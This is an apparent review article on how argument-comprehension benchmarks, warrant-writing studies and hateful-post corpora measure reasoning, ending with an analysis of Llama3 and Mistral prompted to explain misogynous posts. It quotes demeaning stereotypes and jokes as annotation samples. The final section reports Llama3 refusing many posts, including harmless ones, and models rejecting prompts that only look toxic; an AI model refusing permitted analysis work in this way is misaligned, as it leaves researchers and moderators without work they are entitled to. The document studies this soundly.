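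Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT on ARCT 20 times. The best run scored 77 per cent, three points below the average person. The median was 71.2 per cent, and in five runs the model failed to learn the task at all.

Niven and Kao did not trust the result. In one ARCT item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the alternative is that they all do. To choose between them, a reader has to know that Google is a search engine and that redirection would take away the choice. Nothing in the training data supplied that knowledge, so they looked for a shortcut that could give the right answer without it.

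They found it in the wording of the warrants. Certain words appeared more often in right warrants than in wrong ones, and the strongest of these spurious cues was "not". Niven and Kao measured such cues with two quantities. Let *n* be the number of items, and let α be the number in which a cue appears in one warrant but not in the other. Then:

- **Productivity** is the share of those α items in which the warrant containing the cue is the right one.
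- **Coverage** is α / *n*, the share of all items in which the cue could help.

With two warrants to choose from, a cue is useful if its productivity is above 50 per cent. The Google item adds to the coverage of "not" because the word appears in only one warrant, and it raises the cue's productivity because that warrant is right.

| ARCT items | Coverage of "not" | Productivity of "not" |
|---|---|---|
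| All | 64% | 61% |
| Training | 66% | 65% |
| Validation | 44% | 62% |
| Test | 77% | 52% |

The cue probably comes from step 7, in which workers reversed a statement with as few changes as possible, and adding "not" is often the smallest change. Habernal and colleagues had already found a related trace using a simple program that picked whichever warrant read less like ordinary English, on the theory that an edited sentence would be slightly clumsier. It scored 61.7 per cent on the 2016 debates but exactly 50 per cent on those from 2017.

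The word "not" alone cannot explain BERT's score. A system that always chose the warrant with "not", and guessed when both or neither had it, would get about 60 per cent of the training items right but only about 52 per cent of the test items. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and strong ones in pairs such as "will not" and "cannot". They looked only at single words and pairs, so BERT may also have used subtler patterns.

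Next, Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the reason or the claim. A model can't tell whether "most house cats face enemies" is the right warrant without knowing what it is supposed to support, so it should score no better than chance, 50 per cent. BERT's best run reached 71 per cent. Adding the reason raised the score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two. They added these gains to the 71 to account for the whole 77 per cent.

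The sum is not very convincing, since it adds up the best runs of separate experiments. On average, BERT did worse with the reason and the warrants (60.0 per cent) than with the warrants alone (65.6). But the averages still support the main conclusion, because BERT averaged 67.1 per cent with the full argument, so adding both the reason and the claim improved its accuracy by only 1.5 points.

### The mirrored test

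A model can score 71 per cent from the warrants alone, so a shortcut exists, but a model that sees the whole argument might still use the argument. To find out, Niven and Kao made mirrored copies of the items. Habernal and colleagues had written each alternative warrant to lead to the opposite claim, so negating the claim makes the alternative the right answer. The mirrored copy of the Google item claims that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and its right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google.

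The mirrored test contains both copies of every item, so every cue in the warrants points to the wrong answer as often as to the right one. A system that uses only the warrants will choose the same one both times and get one copy right and the other wrong.

Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original items and tested it on the mirrored set. Its best run scored 53 per cent, and the average across runs was 50.4 per cent. They concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

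That holds for BERT as Niven and Kao trained it. BERT could learn to answer the original items from the warrants alone, so the experiment does not show what a model could learn from better data. When they also trained BERT on mirrored items, it did better than chance, but they attributed this to cues that depend on the claim and the warrant together. Mirroring cannot remove such cues, so Niven and Kao had to make sure the training and test sets differed in them.

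A correct answer is evidence of correct inference only when the test rules out shortcuts. Comparison with a human score does not rule them out, because people and BERT answered the same questions by different means. New questions do not rule them out either if the same kind of workers wrote them by the same method. ARCT was unusually easy to repair because its claims could be replaced with their opposites, which is not possible in most datasets.

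### Newer models and larger tests

Later systems have advanced well beyond the networks of 2018, but their scores can't be compared with BERT's without checking what each test measures. *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (Feng and Bikakis, 2026) reports a score of 70 per cent on the 444 original test items for a general inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another. The model was not trained on ARCT, so it cannot have learned which words mark the right warrants in that dataset. It may still use general shortcuts that help, such as treating a negation as a sign of contradiction, and the original items do not rule that out.

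*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 46 argumentation tasks, including ARCT. GPT-4.1, the strongest, averaged a macro-F1 of 0.556 on the five reasoning tasks with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and 0.560 with four (few-shot). The average mixes ARCT with harder tasks, including one with 13 kinds of fallacy to choose from, so it does not show how well the model picks warrants. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its average to 0.465. Other models also got worse, partly because they did not always finish their reasoning. Qwen3-32b failed to finish on 78 per cent of the reasoning items.

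*Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much larger successor to ARCT, with 112,212 questions. The researchers took seven collections of arguments that experts had already analysed, removed one or two parts from each argument, and asked models to pick the missing part from five options. The questions closest to ARCT concern linked premises, which support a conclusion only in combination. On these, GPT-4o averaged a macro-F1 of 49.5, compared with about 20 for random guessing.

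On a collection of scientific papers, GPT-4o scored 90 on chains of premises, compared with 49 to 65 on the other collections. Gemechu and colleagues traced this to the wrong options, which they had drawn at random from the same text. The scientific papers contain 324 argument parts on average, compared with 5 to 26 in the other texts, so the wrong options were often about something else entirely. GPT-4o could therefore pick the right option by its subject, a different shortcut from the one in ARCT, which was in the wording of the right answers.

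Gemechu and colleagues concluded that language models cannot understand argumentative structure. That conclusion is too strong, because the models scored well above chance and newer models did better in their own tests. On one of the hardest question types, GPT-4o scored 32.2 and the newer o1-preview scored 42.0, and both models are now old.

*RGDT-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark of decisions made under rules, such as those in contracts and regulations. One exploratory analysis uses only the responses that reached the correct decision and measures how often a judge ranks a complete justification above an incomplete one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 56.0 per cent as the judge, with 67.6 on contracts and 49.9 on regulations. A model trained on labelled warrants averaged 69.2. The benchmark uses "warrant" to mean the whole justification, but the task is close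 to that of a moderator who has a correct label and wants to know whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

### Writing a warrant instead of choosing one

A moderator has to write the warrant rather than choose between two, and people write very different ones. Boltužić and Šnajder (2016), in *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, showed three annotators 500 pairs of claims and asked them, with no further instructions, to write the premises that would lead from one claim to the other. On average, two annotators' premises for the same pair had 32 per cent of their words in common. One annotator wrote an average of 3.6 premises per pair and another wrote 2.0.

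One pair consists of a comment that marijuana causes "stimulant-induced paranoia" and would surely start a third world war, and the claim that legalising it causes crime. One annotator connected the two with six premises: marijuana is a stimulant, it induces paranoia, paranoia causes war, war causes aggression, aggression is a crime, and "WWIII" stands for the Third World War. Another wrote one sentence, that marijuana leads to irrational paranoia, which can lead to crime. The two answers share few words but express much the same idea, so the 32 per cent overstates the disagreement. Such differences in wording do mean that nobody can mark a written warrant by comparing its words with a model answer.

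Better instructions improve the warrants people write, but only a little. *A Comparative Study on Collecting High-Quality Implicit Reasonings at a Large-scale* (Singh, Reisert and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways of collecting warrants for arguments about zoos, whaling and compulsory voting. Some workers wrote freely, some linked key phrases they had picked from the claim and the premise, and some linked phrases a program had picked. Two experts then rated 50 warrants from each method from 0 to 2. Warrants written freely averaged 1.46, those using the program's phrases 1.55 and those using the workers' own phrases 1.59. The gap is small, and the experts agreed only moderately. Some warrants with all the right key phrases scored 0, including one that said compulsory voting would increase political activism, which would increase political activity.

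Models that write premises go back at least to *Implicit Premise Generation with Discourse-aware Commonsense Knowledge Models* (2021), which describes a language model fine-tuned on short stories with a missing middle and given extra commonsense knowledge. It did best in automatic and human evaluations on three datasets. Scoring generated text remains a problem. Ajjour and colleagues scored their models' text by its similarity in meaning to a reference answer, but this hardly separated the weakest model (0.789) from the strongest (0.865) across all the writing tasks. Gemechu and colleagues had two experts judge GPT-4o's free-text answers on 95 arguments and got an F1 of 25.8, about half its usual multiple-choice score. Most of the bad answers copied parts of the argument that were already stated.

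### Checking written premises by logic

If no model answer exists, one can still use the test that Pastor and Oostdijk gave their annotators, which is to check whether the claim follows once the written premise is added. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) present a system that does this automatically.

The language model DeepSeek v3.2 writes one to three short statements linking the premise to the claim. Other programs turn each sentence into a graph of who did what, and each graph into a logical formula. Sentences rarely repeat each other's words exactly, so the system treats parts of formulas as the same if their wording is similar enough, such as "a tiger walks" and "a tiger moves". Finally, a solver checks whether the premises could all be true while the claim is false. If that is impossible, the claim follows.

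Feng and Hunter ran the system on 250 ARCT arguments. The solver derived the claim in 56.0 per cent of cases with three generated statements, 48.0 per cent with one, and 27.6 per cent with no linking premise. These arguments supposedly have a gap, so the system must be bridging some of the gaps just by treating similar phrases as equivalent. With ARCT's own warrants, which people wrote and checked, the figure was only 29.2 per cent, so the translation into logic evidently loses most of what makes a good warrant work.

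DeepSeek's statements may have done better because they were easier to translate rather than because they were better warrants. The prompt also gave DeepSeek the claim and told it to reason towards it, so its last statement may resemble the claim in wording. As a control, Feng and Hunter had DeepSeek write statements leading to a different conclusion, and the solver rejected these often enough to score an F1 of about 0.7 on the cases where the claim should not follow. But the system cannot distinguish plausible warrants from implausible ones, so "Women are less qualified" would pass as easily as a premise about a five-year rule.

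In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), Feng and Hunter told DeepSeek whether a claim followed from a premise or contradicted it, then asked for the missing steps. To connect "landfills also produce a lot of odor" to "landfills are bad for handling our trash", DeepSeek went from odour through harmful gases, air pollution and ill health to bad waste management. A solver then sorted the claims in 420 pairs into supported, contradicted and unrelated. Its accuracy was 42.6 per cent with no added premises and 55.5 per cent with four steps, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Since DeepSeek already knew the relation, the gain shows that it can justify an answer it has been given, but does not show that it can find the answer.

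The ARCT system also had trouble choosing. It tested each warrant separately, and often found that the claim followed from both or from neither. When Feng and Bikakis ran it on the full ARCT test, it tied on 86.7 per cent of the items and picked the right warrant on 7.4 per cent. They replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score they call logical resistance:

*resistance = ΔT / C − S*

Here ΔT is the extra conflict that arises when the solver forces the claim to be true, C is the most conflict the links between the formulas could produce, and S is the share of the claim that holds without forcing. If a premise fully supports the claim, there is no extra conflict and the whole claim holds without forcing, so the resistance is 0 − 1 = −1. If it fully contradicts the claim, the resistance is 1 − 0 = 1. The system averages the resistance over different guesses about which phrases in the argument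 correspond, then picks the warrant with the lower average.

This cut the ties to 6.9 per cent and raised the share of right answers to 50.9 per cent. With half a point for each tie, the score is 54.3 per cent, not far above guessing. The plain inference model, which uses no logic, beat it by nearly 16 points on ARCT and by at least five on each of four other tasks. The logical method does record the formulas and links behind each choice, which a person can inspect, but on ARCT those choices are often wrong.

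## Datasets that record what hateful posts imply

A logic solver can check whether a claim follows from a warrant, but not whether readers would supply that warrant, so researchers have asked readers. Several corpora of hateful posts pair each post with a short statement of what it implies about a group, and later studies use these statements as reference answers for language models. Some studies call the statements warrants, although the annotators were seldom thinking about arguments when they wrote them.

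### Social Bias Frames

Sap and colleagues called their set of questions about a post "Social Bias Frames". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, answered the questions for 44,671 English posts, and their answers make up the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). About a third of the posts came from Reddit, mostly from forums for offensive jokes, and the rest came from Twitter and hate communities such as the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

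Three workers from the US or Canada read each post and answered these questions:

1. Could the post be offensive, disrespectful or toxic to anyone?
2. Did its author mean to offend?
3. Does it contain or allude to anything sexual?
4. Does it insult a group, or only an individual?
5. Which group does it refer to?
6. What stereotype about that group does it reference or imply?
7. Does the author seem to belong to that group?

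Workers answered the fourth question only if they thought the post might be offensive, and the last three only if it concerned a group.

The implied statements are the answers to the sixth question. For each group, workers wrote two to four short phrases in forms such as "women are ...", without copying from the post. A note told them to give things that "US society (usually wrongly) associates with the group". So workers were supposed to give a stereotype, which may not be the belief that makes the post demeaning. In one joke, a black pupil throws a ball of paper at the bin and misses, and his teacher calls him a disgrace to his race. One recorded phrase is that black people are good at basketball. The joke relies on that stereotype, but a moderator could not tell from the phrase why anyone would object. Another phrase for the same post, that black men are defined by athletic skill, comes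 closer to explaining the objection.

Pairs of workers agreed 76 per cent of the time on whether a post was offensive and 74 per cent on whether it targeted a group. They named exactly the same group 80 per cent of the time. Agreement on all three was moderate after correcting for chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.5. Sap and colleagues do not report how often two workers found the same implied stereotype.

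### The Implicit Hate Corpus

ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, thought existing corpora leaned too heavily on open abuse, and pointed out that 31 per cent of the posts in SBIC are questions that set up a mean joke. They wanted the veiled language of organised hate groups, so they took the three most followed Twitter accounts from each of eight kinds of US hate group and collected 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017. They kept tweets with words typical of each ideology and dropped those that a classifier or a word list marked as openly offensive. Only 3.2 per cent of the hateful tweets in their corpus contain an expletive, compared with 28.5 per cent in SBIC.

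Three crowd workers sorted each tweet into explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. All three agreed on 45.6 per cent of the tweets, and a majority labelled 4,909 tweets as implicit hate. When crowd workers then sorted implicit hate by type, they agreed less than 30 per cent of the time, so ElSherief and colleagues trained three research assistants to do it instead.

| Category | What it covers | Tweets |
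|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Casting the majority as the real victims of racism | 1,538 |
| Incitement to violence | Flaunting the unity of a hate group, or praising its ideology | 1,269 |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Linking a group with crime or terrorism, or denying historical facts such as the Holocaust | 1,133 |
| Inferiority language | Implying that one group is worth less than another | 863 |
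| Irony | Demeaning a group through sarcasm, humour or satire | 797 |
| Threats and intimidation | Threatening a group's safety, rights or opportunities | 666 |
| Other | | 80 |

The last three named categories were rare at first, with only 57 threatening tweets, for example. To find more examples, ElSherief and colleagues used a classifier to search their unlabelled tweets and took posts from SBIC and a corpus of messages from the social network Gab. The research assistants labelled all the additions, bringing the total to 6,346.

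Two annotators then wrote an implied statement for each tweet. Muti and colleagues describe them as experts, but *Latent Hatred* illustrates the task with a Mechanical Turk page, so the annotators may have been crowd workers. On that page, annotators read that an earlier stage had already classified the tweet as implicit hate speech, and were asked for "what the post is actually implying" about the targeted group. Answers had to take a form such as "GROUP are" or "GROUP commit".

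This form suits stereotypes but not every category in the table. One tweet in the threatening category wishes that a man with a gun had been present and tells white people that "they hate us". Its recorded implication is that non-whites hate whites, which leaves out the threat. For a tweet calling for a white revolution, the recorded group is white people, whom the tweet praises, and the implication is that they are superior to other races, which leaves out the call to act.

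### ImplicIT-Mis

Both of these corpora are in English and cover many groups, whereas Muti and colleagues' ImplicIT-Mis is in Italian and covers only women. It contains 1,120 Facebook comments from November 2023 to January 2024. About nine in ten replied to news articles about women, and the rest appeared on the pages of communities known to tolerate misogyny. The sources include 15 news outlets and eight community pages, but 70 per cent of the comments come from readers of two national newspapers, *la Repubblica* and *Il Messaggero*. The comments average 19 tokens (words or punctuation marks), and the shortest is a single token. Muti and colleagues kept the article or post that each comment answered.

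An expert in the subject who has been a target of misogyny chose all the comments by hand. She is also a co-author, according to a footnote in the preprint. Muti and colleagues wanted someone from the group that misogyny harms to help build the corpus. She could recognise insults that an outsider would miss, but no second person judged whether each comment was misogynous, so the corpus has no measure of annotator agreement for its most basic label. It also contains no harmless comments, so a system that labelled everything misogynous would get a perfect score on it.

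Three master's students in natural language processing, all native Italian speakers, wrote implied assumptions for 150 of the comments. The instructions told them that an expert had already judged the comments sexist or misogynous, and asked them to complete this sentence:

*"This comment is misogynous/sexist because it implies that ..."*

Each student wrote 50 explanations in about two hours, more than three times as fast as Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators, who had to reconstruct whole arguments.

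The guidelines gave four worked examples. One is the hiring sentence, explained as implying that women are less qualified than men. The other three spell out an insult or a threat aimed at one woman. One comment calls a contestant on the singing show *X Factor* a "Kinder Bueno eater", which is explained as calling her fat. Another recommends giving a woman 2,000 volts, which is explained as saying she should die in the electric chair. Neither explanation contains a general belief about women. Students who followed these examples could reasonably have restated insults in plain words where a later researcher expects warrants.

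### Comparing explanations with BLEU and BERTScore

The students had explained different comments, so their explanations could not be compared with each other. To see how similar people's explanations were, Muti and colleagues asked another annotator, a master's student in gender studies and criminology, to explain 75 of those comments, 25 from each student. The two sets of explanations scored 0.437 on BLEU and 0.685 on BERTScore, two measures designed to evaluate machine-written text such as translations.

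BLEU counts shared runs of words. It compares a candidate sentence with a reference sentence, and for each length *n* from one to four words, it finds *pₙ*, the share of the candidate's *n*-word runs that also appear in the reference. The score is

*BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)*

where BP is a penalty that lowers the score of candidates shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "women are less qualified than men". The table scores two other explanations, both long enough to escape the penalty.

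| Candidate | *p₁* | *p₂* | *p₃* | *p₄* | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women are less capable than men | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0/3 | 0 |
| Men are less qualified than women | 6/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0.56 |

A close paraphrase scores zero, while a sentence that means the opposite of the reference scores 0.56. BLEU is fairer over a whole set of sentences because it pools the counts before averaging, so a zero count in one sentence doesn't make the whole score zero. But the score still depends more on shared wording than on shared meaning.

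Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed their measure to recognise paraphrases. In one of their examples, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", which means the same as the reference. BERTScore first uses a language model to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. It then matches every word with the most similar word in the other sentence, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Precision *P* is the average best match for the candidate's words, and recall *R* is the average best match for the reference's words. (These are different quantities from a classifier's precision and recall.) The final score combines them:

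*F = 2PR / (P + R)*

In principle the score runs from −1 to 1, but most scores fall in a much narrower range, and even unrelated sentences can score well above zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest rescaling *F* to (*F* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where the baseline *b* is the average score of a million randomly paired sentences. If the baseline for Italian were 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.685 would become 0.37.

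Muti and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled their score, but their English scores for model-written explanations all fall between 0.81 and 0.83, which looks like the narrow range of raw scores. They take 0.685 as a sign that the annotators tended to reach the same conclusions in different words. The score alone cannot confirm this, because every explanation completed the same sentence about a comment on women, so explanations of different comments would also share many words. They could have scored such mismatched pairs as a baseline, or had someone read the 75 pairs and count how many meant the same thing.

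### SBIC+

For English, Muti and colleagues started with the SBIC posts that workers had marked as hateful and as targeting "women" or "feminists". They removed posts that actually targeted other people, such as gay men, and posts with explicit slurs against a group. They combined the remaining 2,344 posts with the 65 tweets about women in the Implicit Hate Corpus to form SBIC+, which has 2,409 messages. Each message keeps the stereotypes or implied statements that the original annotators wrote. A few of the 65 tweets may have come from SBIC, since ElSherief and colleagues had borrowed some posts from it.

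Filtering out slurs does not leave only implicit posts, because jokes can be openly insulting without a slur, and SBIC contains many jokes. Two years later, Crescenzi and colleagues, a team that included Muti, Caselli and Sap, wrote that they could not guarantee that every post in SBIC+ was "genuinely implicit". Many posts were short, sexually explicit jokes, often in the form "what's the difference between women and X?", and some still contained slurs. A search of slang dictionaries found a match for 57.1 per cent of SBIC+ and only 9.7 per cent of ImplicIT-Mis. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the English dictionaries had about 22,000 entries and the Italian one about 530.

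Some posts in SBIC+ may not be misogynous. In one joke, the speaker can't decide whether it has been a good day, because a bus hit their ex but they lost their job as a bus driver. Nothing in the joke identifies the ex as a woman, and it would work just as well if the ex were a man. Another English example in Muti and colleagues' paper is a joke about LGBT people, so their cleaning missed at least one post about another group.

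### Which steps the entries leave out

All the corpora would store the hiring sentence with the belief that women are less qualified. That leaves out the unstated premise that hiring more women would lower standards, and the unstated conclusion that the firm should not try to hire more of them. The premise matters more because it connects the belief about women to the remark about standards. Muti and colleagues include it in the worked example they give language models, where "hiring more women would lower our standards" is the claim and "women are less qualified than men" is the warrant. They also cite Yang and colleagues, who complained in 2023 that existing annotation schemes leave large gaps in reasoning between a message and its implied meaning.

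Other entries record a different part of the argument. The table shows one entry from each original corpus. The Italian example comes from the guidelines for ImplicIT-Mis, and SBIC+ takes its entries from the two English corpora.

| Corpus | Message | Recorded implication | Its part in the argument | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | The writer's problem with Korean artists is not knowing how to pronounce their names | Korean people have weird names | Conclusion | The warrant that names the writer can't pronounce are weird |
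| Implicit Hate Corpus | Mexicans do well in a white-majority country, but they couldn't build one like it themselves | Mexicans are incompetent | Conclusion | The warrant that a country's troubles show how able its people are |
| ImplicIT-Mis | The "Kinder Bueno eater" did not deserve to win *X Factor* | The comment calls the woman fat | Grounds, in plain words | The warrant that a fat woman does not deserve to win a singing contest |

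None of the three recorded implications is the warrant in Toulmin's sense, so the similarity of a model's answer to the recorded one doesn't measure whether the model found the warrant. For the *X Factor* comment, a model that wrote "fat women don't deserve to win" would have found the warrant but would get a low BLEU score against "the comment calls her fat". A model that only translated the insult would score higher.

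Short entries are also easier to guess. Most are familiar stereotypes, so a system can sometimes produce a good match from the group's name alone, without using the rest of the post. Sap and colleagues found that their own model tended to write generic stereotypes about a group unless the post's own words pointed to the right one. Such guesses would be easier to spot if the entries also recorded the intermediate steps, because those steps have to fit the particular post.

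### Error or a second reading

When two annotators write different implications for the same post, they may be expressing the same idea in different words. If the ideas differ, one annotator may have made a mistake, or the post may support both readings.

Some disagreement clearly comes from error, or at least from lack of practice. Crowd workers could not apply the Implicit Hate Corpus's categories reliably, but after seven practice rounds, ElSherief and colleagues' research assistants labelled a test batch of 150 tweets with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, which is on the same scale as alpha. The assistants also removed 756 of the 4,909 tweets that the crowd had labelled implicit hate, about 15 per cent, because they did not consider them hateful.

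Annotators still disagreed after training, with a kappa of 0.55 halfway through the work. Agreement was lowest for irony, at 0.40 in the first batch and 0.31 in the second. Some disagreement is to be expected there, because the writer of an ironic message does not mean it literally. But irony made up only about 3 per cent of the tweets at that stage, so each batch would have held about five ironic ones, and the irony figures are rough.

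Crescenzi and colleagues studied disagreement among experts more directly. Two experts rated how faithful model-written explanations were to the messages, with a kappa of 0.505 for Italian and 0.454 for English. They then discussed the cases on which they differed, clarified the guidelines and rated those cases again separately. Kappa rose to 0.925 for Italian but only to 0.702 for English. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from different understandings of the guidelines. The second figures overstate agreement because the raters had just discussed the same cases, but even then the two still disagreed about some of the English explanations.

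One post in SBIC has more than one legitimate reading. Its writer says that all-female casts bother them, but that they never noticed the hundreds of films they have seen with no female characters. The recorded implications are that women aren't good actors and that women can't be in leading roles. Someone who dislikes all-female casts might hold either belief or both. But the post can also be read naturally as a joke about people who complain about all-female casts, in which case the writer rejects both beliefs. The annotations can still be correct on that reading, because Sap and colleagues ask which stereotype a post references *or* implies, and a joke about a prejudice references it. But reusing a recorded implication as the warrant of a hateful message attributes to the writer a belief the post may be mocking.

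The instructions for the Implicit Hate Corpus and ImplicIT-Mis hide this sort of disagreement. They stated that the post was hateful, and annotators had only to explain why, so an annotator who saw nothing hateful in it still had to write something. If the post were the remark at the meeting in favor of keeping a five-year experience rule, the form would have no space to answer that the remark is only about the rule.

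Muti and colleagues kept all 225 explanations their annotators wrote for 150 comments, of which half have two explanations and half have one. This preserves second readings but also any mistakes, and a researcher comparing a model's answer with the set cannot tell the two apart. An easy check would be to show each annotator the other's explanation and ask whether they accept it. If both annotators accept both explanations, the comment has two readings, and if one withdraws their own, it was probably a mistake.

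## Asking a language model for the warrant before the verdict

Muti and colleagues assembled ImplicIT-Mis and SBIC+ to find out whether language models can work out what a misogynous post leaves unsaid, and whether doing so helps them label it. They asked the models to write the warrant before the label. The order matters because a language model produces its answer word by word, and each word depends on the ones before it, so a warrant written first can influence the label rather than only justify it afterwards.

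The results were poor. The best model's recall on misogynous posts was highest when it gave only a label, without an explanation. In a sample of explanations that the researchers read, about two-thirds of the Italian ones and half of the English ones were wrong. But the design of the test makes the recall figures hard to interpret, and some of the paper's percentages contradict each other.

### The task and the prompts

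Muti and colleagues write *c* for the claim of a message and *W* = {*w₁*, ..., *wₙ*} for the set of warrants that could support it. The model must produce one warrant *w* and use it to decide whether the message is misogynous. Nobody lists the warrants in *W* in advance, and any plausible warrant counts, so a person has to read each answer to judge it.

The researchers compared three types of prompt, each in a zero-shot and a few-shot version. The table describes the few-shot versions.

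| Prompt type | What the model had to write | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Whether the post is misogynous | Three misogynous posts and three harmless ones |
| Assumption first | The implied assumption, then the label | Three misogynous posts |
| Warrant first | The claim, the warrant, then the label | Three misogynous posts |

One of the English examples is the remark "She must be on her period". Its warrant is that women are irrational or overly emotional during their periods, and its claim repeats the remark word for word. The warrant prompt also included the instruction "explain step by step", which is chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

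The models were Meta's Llama3-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, which are small, with roughly eight and seven billion parameters. Llama3 had gone through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but Mistral had not. The researchers also tried three models adapted to Italian on 50 posts, but dropped them because none could write a valid assumption. For comparison, they tested two fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers, bert-hateXplain for English and ALBERTo for Italian.

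### Recall with and without an explanation

Every post in both corpora is misogynous, so Muti and colleagues report only recall.

| Prompt type | Worked examples | Llama3, Italian | Llama3, English | Mistral, Italian | Mistral, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | None | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.050 | 0.319 |
| Label only | Six | 0.738 | 0.719 | 0.259 | 0.416 |
| Assumption first | None | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.050 | 0.259 |
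| Assumption first | Three | 0.480 | 0.616 | 0.461 | 0.685 |
| Warrant first | None | 0.557 | 0.452 | 0.346 | 0.374 |
| Warrant first | Three | 0.725 | 0.594 | 0.556 | 0.604 |

The fine-tuned classifiers reached only 0.380 in Italian and 0.342 in English. Llama3 did best in both languages when the prompt gave it six examples and asked for only a label. In Italian the warrant prompt came close, with a gap of 0.013, or about 15 of the 1,120 comments. The paper gives one result per prompt, so a difference that small may be noise. The assumption prompt did much worse, at 0.480.

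Mistral showed the opposite pattern. Its recall rose from 0.259 to 0.556 in Italian when it wrote a warrant first, and from 0.416 to 0.685 in English when it wrote an assumption first.

The paper says that worked examples raised recall in every setting, but in its table, Llama3's Italian recall with the assumption prompt fell from 0.542 without examples to 0.480 with them.

Llama3's 0.480 with that prompt is probably weak evidence about whether spelling out the assumption helps, because the model seldom spelled it out. It wrote an assumption for only 87 Italian posts and 71 English ones, and otherwise gave just the label. The instructions partly explain this. The Italian zero-shot version asked what the text's implied assumptions were, but then told the model to answer only yes or no and gave it no place to write an assumption.

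The paper is also unclear about how the researchers scored those bare labels. According to a note in the appendix, an answer counted as valid only if the model had written the assumption or warrant. If the 71 English posts come from all of SBIC+, that rule would have capped Llama3's recall with the assumption prompt at 0.03, but the table reports 0.616. Either the count covers a smaller sample or the researchers did not apply the rule.

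### What recall leaves out

Always answering yes would give a recall of 1.0 on both corpora, and answering yes at random 74 per cent of the time would on average match Llama3's best Italian result. A rise in recall between prompts could therefore mean that the model understood more posts, or only that it became more likely to answer yes to any post.

The worked examples make this worse. All the examples in the assumption and warrant prompts are misogynous, so a model that copies their pattern will answer yes. The label-only prompt includes three harmless examples, which help offset this bias. One of the Italian ones recommends sour cream and onion crisps, using a word for "sour" that can also describe a bitter woman, which shows the model that the word alone does not make a post misogynous.

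Mistral's gains may therefore have come entirely from the one-sided examples rather than the warrants. For Llama3, the one-sided examples should have raised recall for the explanation prompts, but those prompts did no better than the label-only one. Writing an explanation may have made Llama3's labels less accurate, offsetting the gain from the examples. The experiment can't separate the effects of the examples and the explanations because the prompts differ in both. Giving every prompt the same six examples, with and without explanations, would have separated them.

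Muti and colleagues point out that Llama3's Italian recall rose by 24 points when they replaced the assumption prompt with the warrant prompt, but the two Italian prompts also differ in smaller ways. The third example is a joke about dating-show contestants in one and the remark about periods in the other. The warrant prompt also asks for step-by-step reasoning and uses the English words "claim" and "warrant" in an Italian question. Any of these differences could have changed the result.

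### How to count a refusal

Llama3 often refused to answer about the English posts, usually because of its safety training. Mistral tended to reply that it needed more context. The main results count both responses as "not misogynous".

An appendix to the paper gives Llama3's scores with refusals counted as "misogynous" instead. If the two sets of scores differ only in how they treat refusals, the difference between them shows roughly how often Llama3 refused. The table shows the result for SBIC+.

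| Prompt type | Worked examples | Labelled misogynous | Refused | All other answers | Recall if refusals count as "misogynous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | None | 60.9% | 0% | 39.1% | 0.609 |
| Label only | Six | 71.9% | 10.8% | 17.3% | 0.827 |
| Assumption first | None | 44.8% | 44.3% | 10.9% | 0.891 |
| Assumption first | Three | 61.6% | 29.8% | 8.6% | 0.914 |
| Warrant first | None | 45.2% | 19.1% | 35.7% | 0.643 |
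| Warrant first | Three | 59.4% | 24.7% | 15.9% | 0.841 |

The ranking of the prompts reverses depending on how refusals are counted. If a refusal counts as "not misogynous", Llama3 does best in English with labels alone. If it counts as "misogynous", both explanation prompts with examples do better than labels alone, and the assumption prompt does best.

Llama3 refused more often when it had to write out the warrant, perhaps because doing so for a misogynous post means writing a demeaning sentence about women, which safety training discourages. With examples, it refused about a quarter of the English posts under the warrant prompt, compared with about a tenth under the label-only prompt. The share of posts it cleared or otherwise failed to label was about the same for both, at 16 and 17 per cent. The warrant prompt's lower English recall therefore comes almost entirely from refusals, and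 is weak evidence of how well Llama3 judged the posts it did answer.

Counting refusals as "misogynous" risks false alarms. The model presumably refuses because it has detected something hateful, but it also refuses harmless posts. In a related experiment in her thesis, Muti asked Llama3-8B whether Italian tweets used ambiguous words, such as the word for "whale", as insults. It refused in 174 cases, and in 51 of those (29 per cent) the word was not an insult. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that safety training made models including Llama3-8B much better at resisting harmful prompts, but also led them to reject more than 20 per cent of prompts that only looked toxic.

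Refusals also occur in large models. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that GPT-5 refused a significant number of items in a hate-detection task, including hateful ones. A moderation team would probably send such posts to a person, so it makes sense to report refusals separately from "yes" and "no" answers.

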